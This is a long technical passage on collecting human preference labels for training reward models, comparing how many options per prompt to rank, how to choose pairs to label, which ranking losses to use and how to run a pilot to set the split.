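A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compared the two splits using current models and human labels. Recent studies with fixed budgets are mostly about other questions. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) divides money between preference data and example answers for supervised fine-tuning. It finds that spending even less than 10% of the budget on example answers greatly improves later preference training when the required style is far from the model's usual one, as in mathematics.

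*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar cost. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data needed a budget about a hundred times larger to match it on helpfulness, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget tested. One widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. Results obtained with a reward model's labels, like those of Song and of Jinnai and Honda, may therefore not carry over to human labels, and results from one group of annotators may not carry over to another.

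Two other studies concern which prompts to label. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) used human-labelled pairs and selected the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance, an estimate of how much preferences differ among a prompt's possible responses. Training on those pairs produced a better model than training on all of them. This shows that a large number of prompts isn't valuable in itself, but the study didn't vary the number of labelled pairs per prompt, which was always one. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats choosing prompts and choosing responses as separate problems. One experiment selected 175 prompts from 1,000, and another selected one pair from eight responses to each prompt. Neither experiment used fewer prompts in order to label more responses to each.

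### The same results in different budget units

Song and colleagues fixed the number of labelled responses, but their full set of scores also allows comparisons at other fixed budgets. The next table shows how much the score changed when each prompt had four options instead of two. The row for annotator time assumes one minute to read a prompt and 30 seconds for each response, as in earlier examples. The last row compares 12,000 prompts with one pair each against 2,000 prompts with six pairs each.

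| What the budget fixes | Prompts with two options | Prompts with four options | OPT, PRO | OPT, supervised | LLaMA, PRO | LLaMA, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tasks | 24,000 | 24,000 | +2.18 | +3.64 | +2.10 | +2.67 |
| Annotator time | 24,000 | 16,000 | +1.34 | +2.37 | +1.26 | +1.67 |
| Labelled responses | 24,000 | 12,000 | +1.52 | +2.43 | +2.34 | +1.50 |
| Separate comparisons | 12,000 | 2,000 | -0.24 | -0.28 | +1.35 | +1.82 |

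Four options have a clear advantage in the first three rows. The advantage disappears for OPT in the last row, where the number of separate comparisons is fixed, as would be expected from the calculation of effective comparisons. This row is a fair test of separate comparisons because a reward model with fixed scores ranks two options in the same order whether they appear alone or as part of a longer ranking.

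In the last row, LLaMA still did better with four options, despite having a sixth as many prompts and no more pairs. Possible reasons are better text to imitate and the added responses from Curie and Alpaca. Song and colleagues also note that LLaMA scored well after training on only 3,000 prompts and improved more slowly than OPT as the data grew.

Jinnai and Honda's results depend even more on whether the budget counts prompts or labelled responses. When they kept all the prompts and let the number of labels grow, the score rose from 1,059 with two options to 1,106 with four, 1,225 with eight and 1,263 with 128 (the scores for four and eight come from single runs). A buyer charged per ranking task would therefore choose the largest set that annotators could manage. When the number of labelled responses was fixed, eight options scored 1,047. Cutting the prompts to a quarter thus lowered the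 score by about 178 points, which cancelled the whole gain from the extra options.

Wang and colleagues' search experiment shows the same reversal. Four relevant passages on every query gave a top-ten score of 30.57, compared with 29.83 for one passage on every query. When the number of positive labels was fixed, four passages per query meant fewer queries, and the score was 26.57. Larger sets always helped in Lee and colleagues' simulations, but these fixed the number of ranking tasks, so larger sets did not reduce the number of prompts.

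These studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. More labels per prompt helped whenever the number of prompts stayed the same. When the number of labelled responses was fixed instead, four options per prompt did better than two in Song and colleagues' experiment and about as well as two in Jinnai and Honda's. Using 128 options did far worse. None of the experiments measured how long annotators took, so the row for annotator time depends on assumed reading speeds and leaves out rereading.

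## Choosing which responses and pairs to label

Generating another response with a language model costs very little, but a person may need a minute or more to judge it. A team can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and pay annotators to label only a few. For example, labelling two of eight responses per prompt covers as many prompts as generating only two, and the team can still use the other six to decide which two to label.

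### Selecting two responses out of 128

Jinnai and Honda designed their method, Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization, for this situation. The language model first generates up to 128 responses to a prompt. A smaller model then turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity u of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The method scores every possible pair and sends only the pair with the highest score to the annotator. The score is

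$$\bar{u}(y_1) + \bar{u}(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

where ū(y) is a response's average similarity to the other responses and λ is the weight given to diversity. With 128 responses, there are 8,128 pairs to score. The method can also select larger sets, but the experiments used pairs.

The first two terms raise the scores of typical responses. Earlier research on translation and summarisation found that the text most similar to a model's other attempts is often a good one. The last term lowers the score of a pair whose members resemble each other. Suppose two near-copies of the most common answer each have an average similarity of 0.8 and a similarity to each other of 0.98. Two less typical answers each have an average similarity of 0.7 and a similarity to each other of 0.5. The near-copies score higher when λ is 0 (1.6 against 1.4), but the less typical pair scores higher when λ is 1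 (0.9 against 0.62).

The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm when every plan used all the prompts and two labels per prompt. The last column shows how often Eurus, the scoring model, rated the trained model's response higher than the original Mistral's.

| How the pair was chosen | Score | Standard deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,059 | 11 | 57.1% |
| λ = 0 | 999 | 1 | 55.3% |
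| λ = 0.5 | 1,094 | 14 | 60.3% |
| λ = 1 | 1,105 | 15 | 60.3% |
| λ = 2 | 1,086 | 10 | 59.8% |

Picking the two most typical responses, with no weight on diversity (λ = 0), did worse than picking two at random. The most typical responses are often nearly the same, so the model learns little from a choice between them. The same thing happened when Jinnai and Honda used Mistral's responses to train Dolly, the smaller model. The score was -1,249 with λ = 0, -1,214 with random pairs and -1,178 with λ = 1.

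The gain from a λ of 1 over random pairs from the same sampling setting is about four standard errors. However, random pairs from the more predictable setting (p = 0.8) scored 1,089, which leaves a gap of 16 points that could be due to chance. The benefit also varied with the task. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, selection raised the score from 434 to 503, close to the 526 from labelling all 128 responses to every prompt. On the helpfulness data, it raised the score by only 12 points, about one standard error, and random pairs scored slightly higher under the second scoring model.

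Typical responses are also not always good ones. If a model usually makes the same mistake on a tax question, the most typical answers will contain that mistake, and the annotator may never see a correct one.

### Choosing comparisons for the information they add

Jinnai and Honda's method considers one prompt at a time, so it could choose the same kind of contrast on every prompt. Optimal design, a long-established branch of statistics, plans the whole set of questions together. For a reward with several features, the Fisher information is a matrix:

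$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

Here z_i is the vector of differences between the two responses' features in comparison i, and p_i is the chance that the annotator prefers the first. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of this matrix. The reward weights that fit the data well form a region whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means less uncertainty about all the weights together.

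Suppose a buyer can afford 100 comparisons to learn how much annotators value worked examples and formulas. In each pair, one response has either an extra example or an extra formula. If the responses are about equally good, m comparisons on examples and 100 - m on formulas give an information matrix with determinant m(100 - m)/16, which is largest at 50 of each. A split of 90 and 10 leaves a region of uncertainty 67% larger than an even split does. Spending all 100 on examples gives a determinant of 0, because none of the comparisons test formulas.

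Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this approach to rankings. Each of L prompts comes with a fixed list of K responses, and the plan gives list i a probability π(i) of going to the annotator. The researchers choose the probabilities that maximise

$$\log \det \left( \sum_{i=1}^{L} \pi(i) \sum_{j<k} z_{i,j,k}\, z_{i,j,k}^\top \right)$$

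where the inner sum covers every pair of responses in a list. They leave out the factor p(1-p), which depends on the unknown rewards, so they can compute the whole plan before anyone labels anything.

They prove that this plan also minimises the greatest uncertainty about any one list. If the reward has d features, the plan needs at most d(d+1)/2 different lists (666 for 36 features), however many are available. They also give an example in which random selection does badly because all but one of L prompts offer the same contrast. Random selection reaches the exceptional prompt only once in every L tasks on average, and the bound on its error grows with L, while the bound for the planned design does not.

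In simulations, the researchers counted the pairs of responses that the learned reward put in the wrong order. The table shows how many ranking tasks their method needed to match the best result of any alternative they tried.

| Data | Prompts | Options per prompt | Tasks for the best alternative | Tasks for the planned design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
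| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

Savings on real annotation are likely to be smaller, because the simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model and their rewards were an exact weighted sum of the features used for planning. The limit of 666 lists depends on the same assumption. Real prompts also differ in ways the features miss, so a buyer who plans this way would probably do better to label many selected prompts once than to label a few repeatedly.

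### Choosing sets from a larger pool

Mukherjee and colleagues take each list of responses as given, but a buyer who has generated 100 responses to a prompt must also choose which ones to show annotators. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) makes the search manageable by building the plan in steps. Each step examines a random sample of sets, finds the one in the sample that would raise the log-determinant fastest, and gives it some of the plan's probability. A set's value is the sum of its pairs' values, so 4,950 pair values are enough to evaluate any set drawn from the 100 responses.

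The researchers tested the method on two search collections with 100 candidate answers per question and on Nectar, which has seven. With simulated rankings, the sets the method chose produced fewer ordering errors than random sets or sets chosen by clustering. The method also beat random selection when the feedback came from the search collections' own rankings, although that feedback contained no noise. In both experiments, errors also fell as the sets grew larger and the number of ranking tasks stayed the same.

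The computation can be slow. For one question with 161,700 possible sets of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server. The researchers found that about 100 steps, or less than three minutes, were usually enough. Choosing four options from 16 candidates gives only 1,820 possible sets.

### Choosing prompts as labels arrive

A buyer can update the labeling plan after each batch of labels instead of fixing it in advance. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt and pair of responses whose estimated reward difference is currently least certain. They then collect the label, update the reward model and choose again.

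They also prove that picking prompts at random can fail. In their example, labels on all but one of N prompts give the same information, and a model trained on it chooses the wrong response on the remaining prompt. If the buyer labels 500 of 10,000 prompts at random, there is at least a 90% chance that the model will make this mistake. They prove that with active selection, the shortfall in reward on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. But these results concern only the worst prompt, and a model that fails on one of the example's 10,000 prompts would still do well for almost every user.

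Das and colleagues' experiments measured average performance. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labeled the more positive text as preferred. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the 5,000 available pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The researchers then used reward models to train GPT-2 itself. The version based on an actively chosen 10% of the pairs beat the version based on a random 40% by 60 to 40. Positive sentiment is simple to learn, which may explain why so few labels were enough.

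The second experiment used Anthropic's data and Google's small Gemma 2B model. With 2,000 labels each, active selection again beat random selection by 60 to 40, according to a reward model. However, the researchers had built the pool to make selection matter, so about 56% of its pairs were close calls, compared with 43% of the pairs they drew from.

### Close calls between different responses

Yang and colleagues, who labelled one pair from every eight responses, found that pairs with a small predicted difference in reward were generally more useful than random pairs or pairs with a large difference. This appears to conflict with Jinnai and Honda's finding that labelling similar responses provides little information. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) show how both findings can hold by using the Fisher information, which depends on both p(1-p) and the difference in features.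 Near-copies have a high p(1-p) but almost no difference in features. An obvious choice, which they compare to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, has a low p(1-p).

The most informative pairs are therefore very different responses that are about equally good. Suppose one worked example and one formula each add 1 to the reward. If one response has two more examples and the other has two more formulas, they are equally good, and the comparison gives one unit of information about each feature. If one response has two more of both, the annotator will pick it 98% of the time, and the comparison gives 0.07 units about each. If two near-copies differ by a tenth of an example, the comparison gives 0.0025 units about examples and none about formulas.

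Labeling one closely matched pair provides only part of the information needed. The label on the first pair shows whether annotators prefer examples to formulas, but not how much they value either. A D-optimal design accounts for this by evaluating the pairs as a set.

When responses differ only in overall quality, pairs with a moderate difference in reward are more useful to label than the closest calls. If Δ is the difference in reward and p is the probability that the annotator picks the better response, the information about the scale of the rewards is proportional to Δ²p(1-p). This peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where p is 92%. At a difference of 0.5, it is less than a seventh of the peak. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend moderate differences.

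They tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule chose the pairs whose responses were predicted to be closest, and another chose those with the largest predicted differences. Two versions of the D-optimal rule performed best and most consistently. Both take their features from the layer just before the reward model's final one. They also use the reward model's predictions in place of p, so they need a reward model that is already reasonably accurate. In a first round with no such model, a buyer can still select for diversity, which requires only embeddings.

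### Comparing responses to different prompts

If the responses to one prompt are too alike, annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. An annotator might see an explanation of compound interest and a poem about autumn, each with its prompt, and choose the better response. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, because a reward model scores each response together with its prompt.

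Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that labels are more accurate when annotators compare responses to different prompts. Such responses usually differ more in reward because average response quality also varies from prompt to prompt. If the rewards for responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model would label 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, they would label 72.5% of pairs from different prompts correctly. The researchers prove that accuracy is at least as high with different prompts whenever the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak and accuracy rises with the reward difference at a diminishing rate.

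More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better reward model. Part of the extra difference in reward between responses to different prompts comes from the prompts' overall reward levels, which don't affect best-of-n sampling. Sun and colleagues therefore tested the reward models by using them to pick the best of 500 responses. They generated two responses to each training prompt with six language models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the others. They then used a gold reward model to make 40,000 noisy comparisons, either between responses to the same prompt or between responses drawn at random from the whole dataset. Training on comparisons across prompts led to better choices on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, with each of three types of reward model.

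To find out why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and ranked them by gold score. When they used the two middle responses, which were close in quality, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts did much better. When they used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, comparing across prompts added much less, though it did no obvious harm. Two random responses differed on average by about as much as the two middle ones, so ordinary sampling may often produce pairs that are too alike.

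Shen and colleagues also report that allowing comparisons across prompts made selected labels considerably more efficient.

Sun and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons, but comparing responses to different prompts takes longer because the annotator must read two prompts instead of one. If a prompt takes one minute to read and a response takes 30 seconds, each comparison takes three minutes instead of two. At the average text lengths in Meta's tables, the second prompt adds only 6% to the reading for chat, but 83% when the prompts are long documents to summarise.

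### Whether people can make these comparisons

The gold reward model scores every response, so it can compare a poem with a financial explanation as easily as two poems. People may find the first comparison difficult or meaningless. They may also choose the subject they like better, which would teach the reward model nothing about writing a good answer. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference in reward, which rules out these problems.

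The gold model's rankings across prompts may not mean much either. If the model learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine each prompt's overall reward level, no human judgement supports its ranking of the poem against the explanation. The experiment also used the gold scores to evaluate the final result, so it rewarded agreement with the gold model even where people might disagree with it.

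Sun and colleagues defend the idea by arguing that the Bradley-Terry model does not require two responses to share a prompt and is traditionally used to compare randomly paired players. They also cite a training method, based on how people learn, that compares responses to similar questions as well as identical ones. These arguments show that a reward model can use such labels, but not that people can provide them reliably. An annotator deciding whether a poem fulfils its request better than an explanation fulfils another has to judge each against its own standard. This is close to absolute grading, which Ziegler and colleagues found people struggled to do consistently.

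Comparing answers to similar prompts, such as explanations of compound interest and inflation for the same twelve-year-old, would be easier. A buyer can also keep to one prompt and choose responses that clearly differ in quality, since comparisons across prompts helped much less when the responses differed widely in quality. Sun and colleagues found such responses using gold scores, which a buyer won't have. A buyer could use embeddings instead, but they measure differences in meaning, and two very different answers can be equally good.

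### How similarity should change the number of options

The earlier count of effective comparisons assumed that responses to every prompt were equally varied. If the features of one prompt's responses have a tenth of the usual variance, a ranking of four gives 0.38 effective comparisons instead of 3.83. An annotator would have to rank eight of these near-copies to give as much information as one comparison between two ordinary responses.

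Often only some of the responses to a prompt are alike. By the same calculation, adding a third response to a pair adds 1.33 effective comparisons if it is distinct from the first two. A copy of one of them adds 0.56 if the annotator judges it afresh, because it acts as a repeated judgement, and nothing if the annotator recognises it and gives it the same rank. With prompts and responses of the average length in Meta's chat data, reading the copy takes almost half as long as reading a new prompt with two responses.

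If all the responses to a prompt are similar, each comparison is noisier. Generating more varied responses, as Zhang and colleagues did, addresses the cause and uses none of the labelling budget. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold rise in the within-prompt variance roughly triples the recommended number of options, so the rule seems to favour adding options when responses are similar. But it assumes independent errors, and an annotator who misjudges one near-copy will probably misjudge the others in the same way.

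A sensible limit on K is therefore the number of distinct answers among the candidates. If a model gives the same answer to a factual question in 15 of 16 attempts, the buyer should show that answer once, alongside the one different answer. If a request for a short story produces four different plots, showing all four can be worth the reading time.

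## Training a reward model on several options per prompt

Poor training can waste much of the information in a ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how this happened with InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers split each ranking into pairs, shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset and trained the reward model on it. The model overfit in a single pass over the data.

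### Why shuffled pairs cause overfitting

A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. A model adjusts its weights after every batch of examples, and shuffling usually puts those eight pairs into different batches, so the model trains on the same response eight times in one pass. The researchers had found that repeated passes quickly led to overfitting, and shuffling has a similar effect within a single pass.

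They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a batch. The model scores each response once, the loss combines all 36 pairs, and the weights change once. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy and log loss (the average penalty per comparison) on held-out data. Each batch had 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs.

Grouping the pairs also saves computation. Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately takes 72 forward passes, each of which runs the model on the prompt and one response. Scoring each response once takes nine passes. With four responses, the number falls from 12 to four.

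Other teams report conflicting results from training a reward model on the same data more than once. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass. But in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in preference learning, accuracy on evaluation data did not fall significantly even after five passes. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while log loss also penalises overconfidence, so a model can become badly overconfident without losing accuracy. OpenAI's researchers saw the damage from extra passes in the log loss.

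### Three losses for one ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. The Plackett-Luce loss uses the whole ranking as three successive choices:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\log\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} - \log\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} - \log\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

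The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^{-z}), where z is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Applied to all the derived pairs, it gives

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = \ell(r_A - r_B) + \ell(r_A - r_C) + \ell(r_A - r_D) + \ell(r_B - r_C) + \ell(r_B - r_D) + \ell(r_C - r_D)$$

The third option is to train on the best and worst responses only:

$$L_{\text{ends}} = \ell(r_A - r_D)$$

Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 0, which puts B and C in the wrong order. The table shows each loss before and after swapping those two rewards. The last four columns show how strongly training pushes each of the original rewards up or down.

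| Loss | Before | After | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 1.97 | 1.16 | +0.36 | +0.67 | -0.78 | -0.24 |
| All derived pairs | 2.24 | 1.24 | +0.44 | +0.88 | -0.88 | -0.44 |
| Best and worst only | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 | -0.05 |

When training uses all derived pairs, the push on a response is the number of pairs it won minus the number the model predicted it would win. B won two of its three pairs and the model predicted 1.12 wins, so the push on B is 0.88.

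The first two losses correct the mistake. The pairwise loss ignores the errors that the six pairs share, which loses little information with four options but makes the data look like more evidence than it is. Training on the best and worst keeps only one of the six pairs, so it doesn't directly adjust the scores of B and C, even though the annotator spent time reading and ranking them. Jinnai and Honda trained on pairs of this kind in their experiments.

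### When derived pairs bias the estimate

Statisticians use the term rank-breaking for splitting a ranking into pairs. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) gives a test for whether a rank-breaking method produces consistent estimates when rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. For any two options, among the rankings in which the method keeps their pair, the odds that the first beats the second must be the same as in a direct comparison.

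Keeping only the best and worst options fails this test. Suppose three explanations of compound interest have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In a direct comparison, the first explanation beats the second 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. In full rankings of all three, the first comes top and the second bottom 17.9% of the time, and the reverse happens 2.9% of the time, which gives odds of 6.1 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these best-worst pairs would put the two rewards about 1.8 apart instead of 1.

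For options with nearly equal rewards, the Plackett-Luce formula implies that this method exaggerates differences by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K-1). That is 1.83 for four options and 2.72 for nine, and collecting more rankings doesn't reduce it. If every difference grows by the same factor, best-of-n sampling is unaffected because the order stays the same. But in reinforcement learning, rewards that are 1.83 times too large make the penalty for moving away from the original model 1.83 times weaker relative to the reward. If the number of options varies between prompts, the exaggeration varies too.

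Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe a simpler rule based on positions in the ranking. A method that compares one position with any lower position must compare that position with every lower one. Using all the derived pairs satisfies the rule, and so does comparing the winner with each of the other options. Winner feedback on four options can therefore safely become three pairs.

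Using only neighbouring pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D) breaks the rule. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that neighbouring pairs give a consistent estimate only when all the options are equally good. In their simulations with ten options, using all the pairs was about as accurate as maximum likelihood on the full rankings, but using only neighbouring pairs was less accurate.

The rule also applies when annotators name only the best and worst of four options. If they name A as best and D as worst, their answer settles five of the six pairs, all but B and C. Only A's three pairs are safe to use, because B and C are compared with D but not with each other. An exact likelihood can use the whole answer by adding the probabilities of the two possible rankings, A-B-C-D and A-C-B-D. This takes much more computation with nine options, because the middle seven could be in any of 5,040 orders.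 *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) proposes a compromise that recovers some of the discarded information and lets the analyst choose how much computation to use.

Tied responses leave similar gaps. Khetan and Oh's proofs don't cover ties that annotators choose to give, because the proofs assume the form of the answer is fixed in advance.

Even among consistent methods, the weights on the pairs affect accuracy. Khetan and Oh divide the weight of each pair by the number of options ranked below its winner. In the ranking A > B > C > D, A's three pairs get a weight of 1/3 each, B's two get 1/2 each and C's one gets 1, so each of the three choices in the Plackett-Luce formula has a total weight of 1. In simulations where users ranked the top items in sets of 128, these weights were as accurate as maximum likelihood and more accurate than equal weights. For smaller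 sets with nearly equal rewards, the gain is modest. By the earlier calculation, the weights raise the number of effective comparisons from 3.6 to 3.7 for a ranking of four and from 10.8 to 11.9 for a ranking of nine, where the full Plackett-Luce loss gives 12.3.

These results assume that people choose according to the Plackett-Luce model. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers a broader family, in which the random error in each option's perceived value can follow many distributions, including the normal. If annotators rank every option, the share of rankings that put one option above another is still an unbiased estimate of how often people prefer the first to the second. A buyer who has full rankings and doubts the Plackett-Luce model therefore has a good reason to use all the pairs derived from them.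 The Bradley-Terry formula may still convert those shares into slightly wrong rewards.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the Plackett-Luce model fits poorly. This time, maximum likelihood did better than using all the pairs. But the researchers treated the maximum likelihood estimate from the full dataset as the truth, so the test favoured that method.

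### Weighting prompts with different numbers of options

If training simply adds up the loss on every derived pair, a prompt with nine options has 36 times the weight of a prompt with two. The reward model then fits the prompts with the longest rankings at the expense of the others. The usual remedy is to average the pairs within each prompt:

$$L(x) = \frac{2}{K_x(K_x-1)} \sum_{i \succ j} \ell(r_i - r_j)$$

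Here K_x is the number of options for prompt x, and the sum covers every pair in which response i ranked above response j. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses this loss, written with a single K even though the rankings had four to nine responses. Each prompt needs its own K when the sets differ in size. If every prompt has the same number of options, the division changes only the overall scale of the loss.

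Suppose a dataset has 9,000 prompts with two options each and 1,000 with nine each. The table shows how much weight the nine-option prompts receive when rewards are nearly equal.

| Loss | Weight of a nine-option prompt relative to a two-option prompt | Nine-option prompts' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, added up | 36 | 80% |
| Plackett-Luce, added up | 12.3 | 58% |
| Khetan and Oh's weights, added up | 8 | 47% |
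| All pairs, averaged within each prompt | 1 | 10% |

A nine-option ranking should get more weight than a single comparison because it contains more information, but all of that information concerns one prompt. The variance formula from the earlier section on new prompts gives a rough guide to how much more. The most precise average weights each prompt by 1/(σ_b² + σ_w²/m_K), where σ_b² is the between-prompt variance, σ_w² is the within-prompt variance, and m_K is the prompt's number of effective comparisons. If the two variances are equal, a nine-option prompt should get 1.85 times the weight of a two-option prompt. If the within-prompt variance is nine times the between-prompt variance, it should get 5.8 times the weight.

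Averaging the loss within each prompt is therefore close to the best choice in the first case, but it gives long rankings too little weight in the second. Summing the loss over all pairs gives long rankings too much weight in both cases. A buyer who has estimated the variances can multiply each prompt's averaged loss by the weight from the formula.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares these losses on a simulated robot arm trained to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. Instead of human annotators, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accepts images, ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. A small neural network then learned a reward from the rankings.

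After a warm-up, each run had 182 training rounds with four queries per round, or 728 queries in total. The researchers trained some reward models with the Plackett-Luce loss and others with the Bradley-Terry loss on all derived pairs. They trained a third group on separate pairs, using the same number of queries. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, also used pairs but called the vision-language model twice per pair, first to describe the images and then to choose between them. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five runs.

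| Training method | Images per query | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| All derived pairs | 3 | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| All derived pairs | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| All derived pairs | 5 | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |
| Separate pairs | 2 | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
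| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |

The choice of loss made no clear difference. The largest contrast was on the button task with five images, where the success rate was 26% with Plackett-Luce and 7% with derived pairs. That difference had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaged over all tasks and ranking sizes, derived pairs did slightly better, at 54% against 52%. Results varied so much between runs that the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

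Longer rankings didn't clearly help either, even though the budget favoured them by counting each ranking as one query. A ranking of five images should be worth 5.4 effective comparisons, yet neither loss did better on average with five images than with separate pairs. The researchers conclude that Plackett-Luce is competitive because, on each task, at least one of its three ranking sizes did about as well as the other methods or better. Picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results gives Plackett-Luce an advantage over a method with only one size.

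The images in a query may have been too alike for longer rankings to add much, since the researchers drew them at random from the robot's past attempts. In a small test on the drawer task, they instead chose images from different stages of the task and used one ranking of three images per round. The success rate of Plackett-Luce training rose from 27% to 93% over three runs.

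## Running a pilot, setting the split and checking the result

To use the formula for the error variance V(K), a buyer needs the time each prompt takes, the time each option takes, and the between-prompt and within-prompt variances. A pilot can estimate all four for a small share of the budget. The pilot below is original to this report and is designed for a buyer with 1,000 hours of annotator time. It assumes 60 seconds per prompt and 45 seconds per option, which the pilot would check.

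### A 60-hour pilot

The buyer draws 300 prompts at random from the kinds users are expected to send and generates six responses to each. Three annotators work on each prompt. One compares two of the responses, a second ranks those two and two more, and a third ranks all six. At the assumed speeds the tasks take 150, 240 and 330 seconds, so the pilot takes 60 hours of annotation. Each annotator should do tasks of all sizes in mixed order, so that differences in speed between people aren't mistaken for an effect of list length.

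A straight line through the three average times gives the time per option (its slope) and the time per prompt (its intercept). If individual times have a standard deviation of 100 seconds, 300 tasks of each size give standard errors of about 2 seconds for the time per option and 9 seconds for the time per prompt. The buyer should use means rather than medians, because slow tasks cost money too. If six options take 400 seconds instead of the 330 the line predicts, annotators are probably rereading, and the measured times are a better guide than the line.

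Next, the buyer cuts the six-option rankings into training sets of equal cost. Dropping a response from a ranking leaves a ranking of the others, so one set of labels can imitate several splits. With 60 prompts held out for testing, the other 240 can supply any of these ten-hour plans:

| Options per prompt | Prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 150 |
| 3 | 185 | 195 |
| 4 | 150 | 240 |
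| 6 | 109 | 330 |

The buyer trains a reward model on each plan, tests it on the 60 prompts, and rotates the groups until every prompt has been in the test set once. The result depends on which prompts and options are chosen, so the buyer needs to repeat the whole process over several dozen random draws. Each plan should get the same number of training updates. With so little data, it is safer to train only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does with Gemma 2.

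Comparing these reward models can reveal a large mistake, but it isn't precise enough to choose between three and four options per prompt. Under the assumptions used for the test set below, the difference in accuracy between two plans has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and randomness in training adds to this.

### Estimating the two variances

The variances are a finer guide. The buyer picks one quantity to estimate, such as how strongly human preferences follow the scores of an existing reward model. That strength is a single weight in the Bradley-Terry formula. The buyer fits it to one random pair from each six-option ranking, then to the full rankings with the Plackett-Luce formula.

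Each fit needs a standard error clustered by prompt, which allows for judgements on the same prompt being related. Squaring it and multiplying by the number of prompts gives the variance per prompt, v. A ranking of six is worth 7.1 effective comparisons, so

$$v_2 = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2, \qquad v_6 = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{7.1}$$

Suppose v₂ is 2.00 and v₆ is 1.14. Subtracting gives 0.86 = 0.86σ_w², so both variances are 1. If v₆ were almost as high as v₂, nearly all the variance would lie between prompts and extra options would add little.

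With 300 prompts, each v has a standard error of roughly 8% if the prompts' contributions follow a normal distribution, which is precise enough to distinguish variance ratios that differ by a factor of four. The buyer should repeat the calculation for a few other features, such as response length, because annotators may value one feature consistently and another only on certain prompts.

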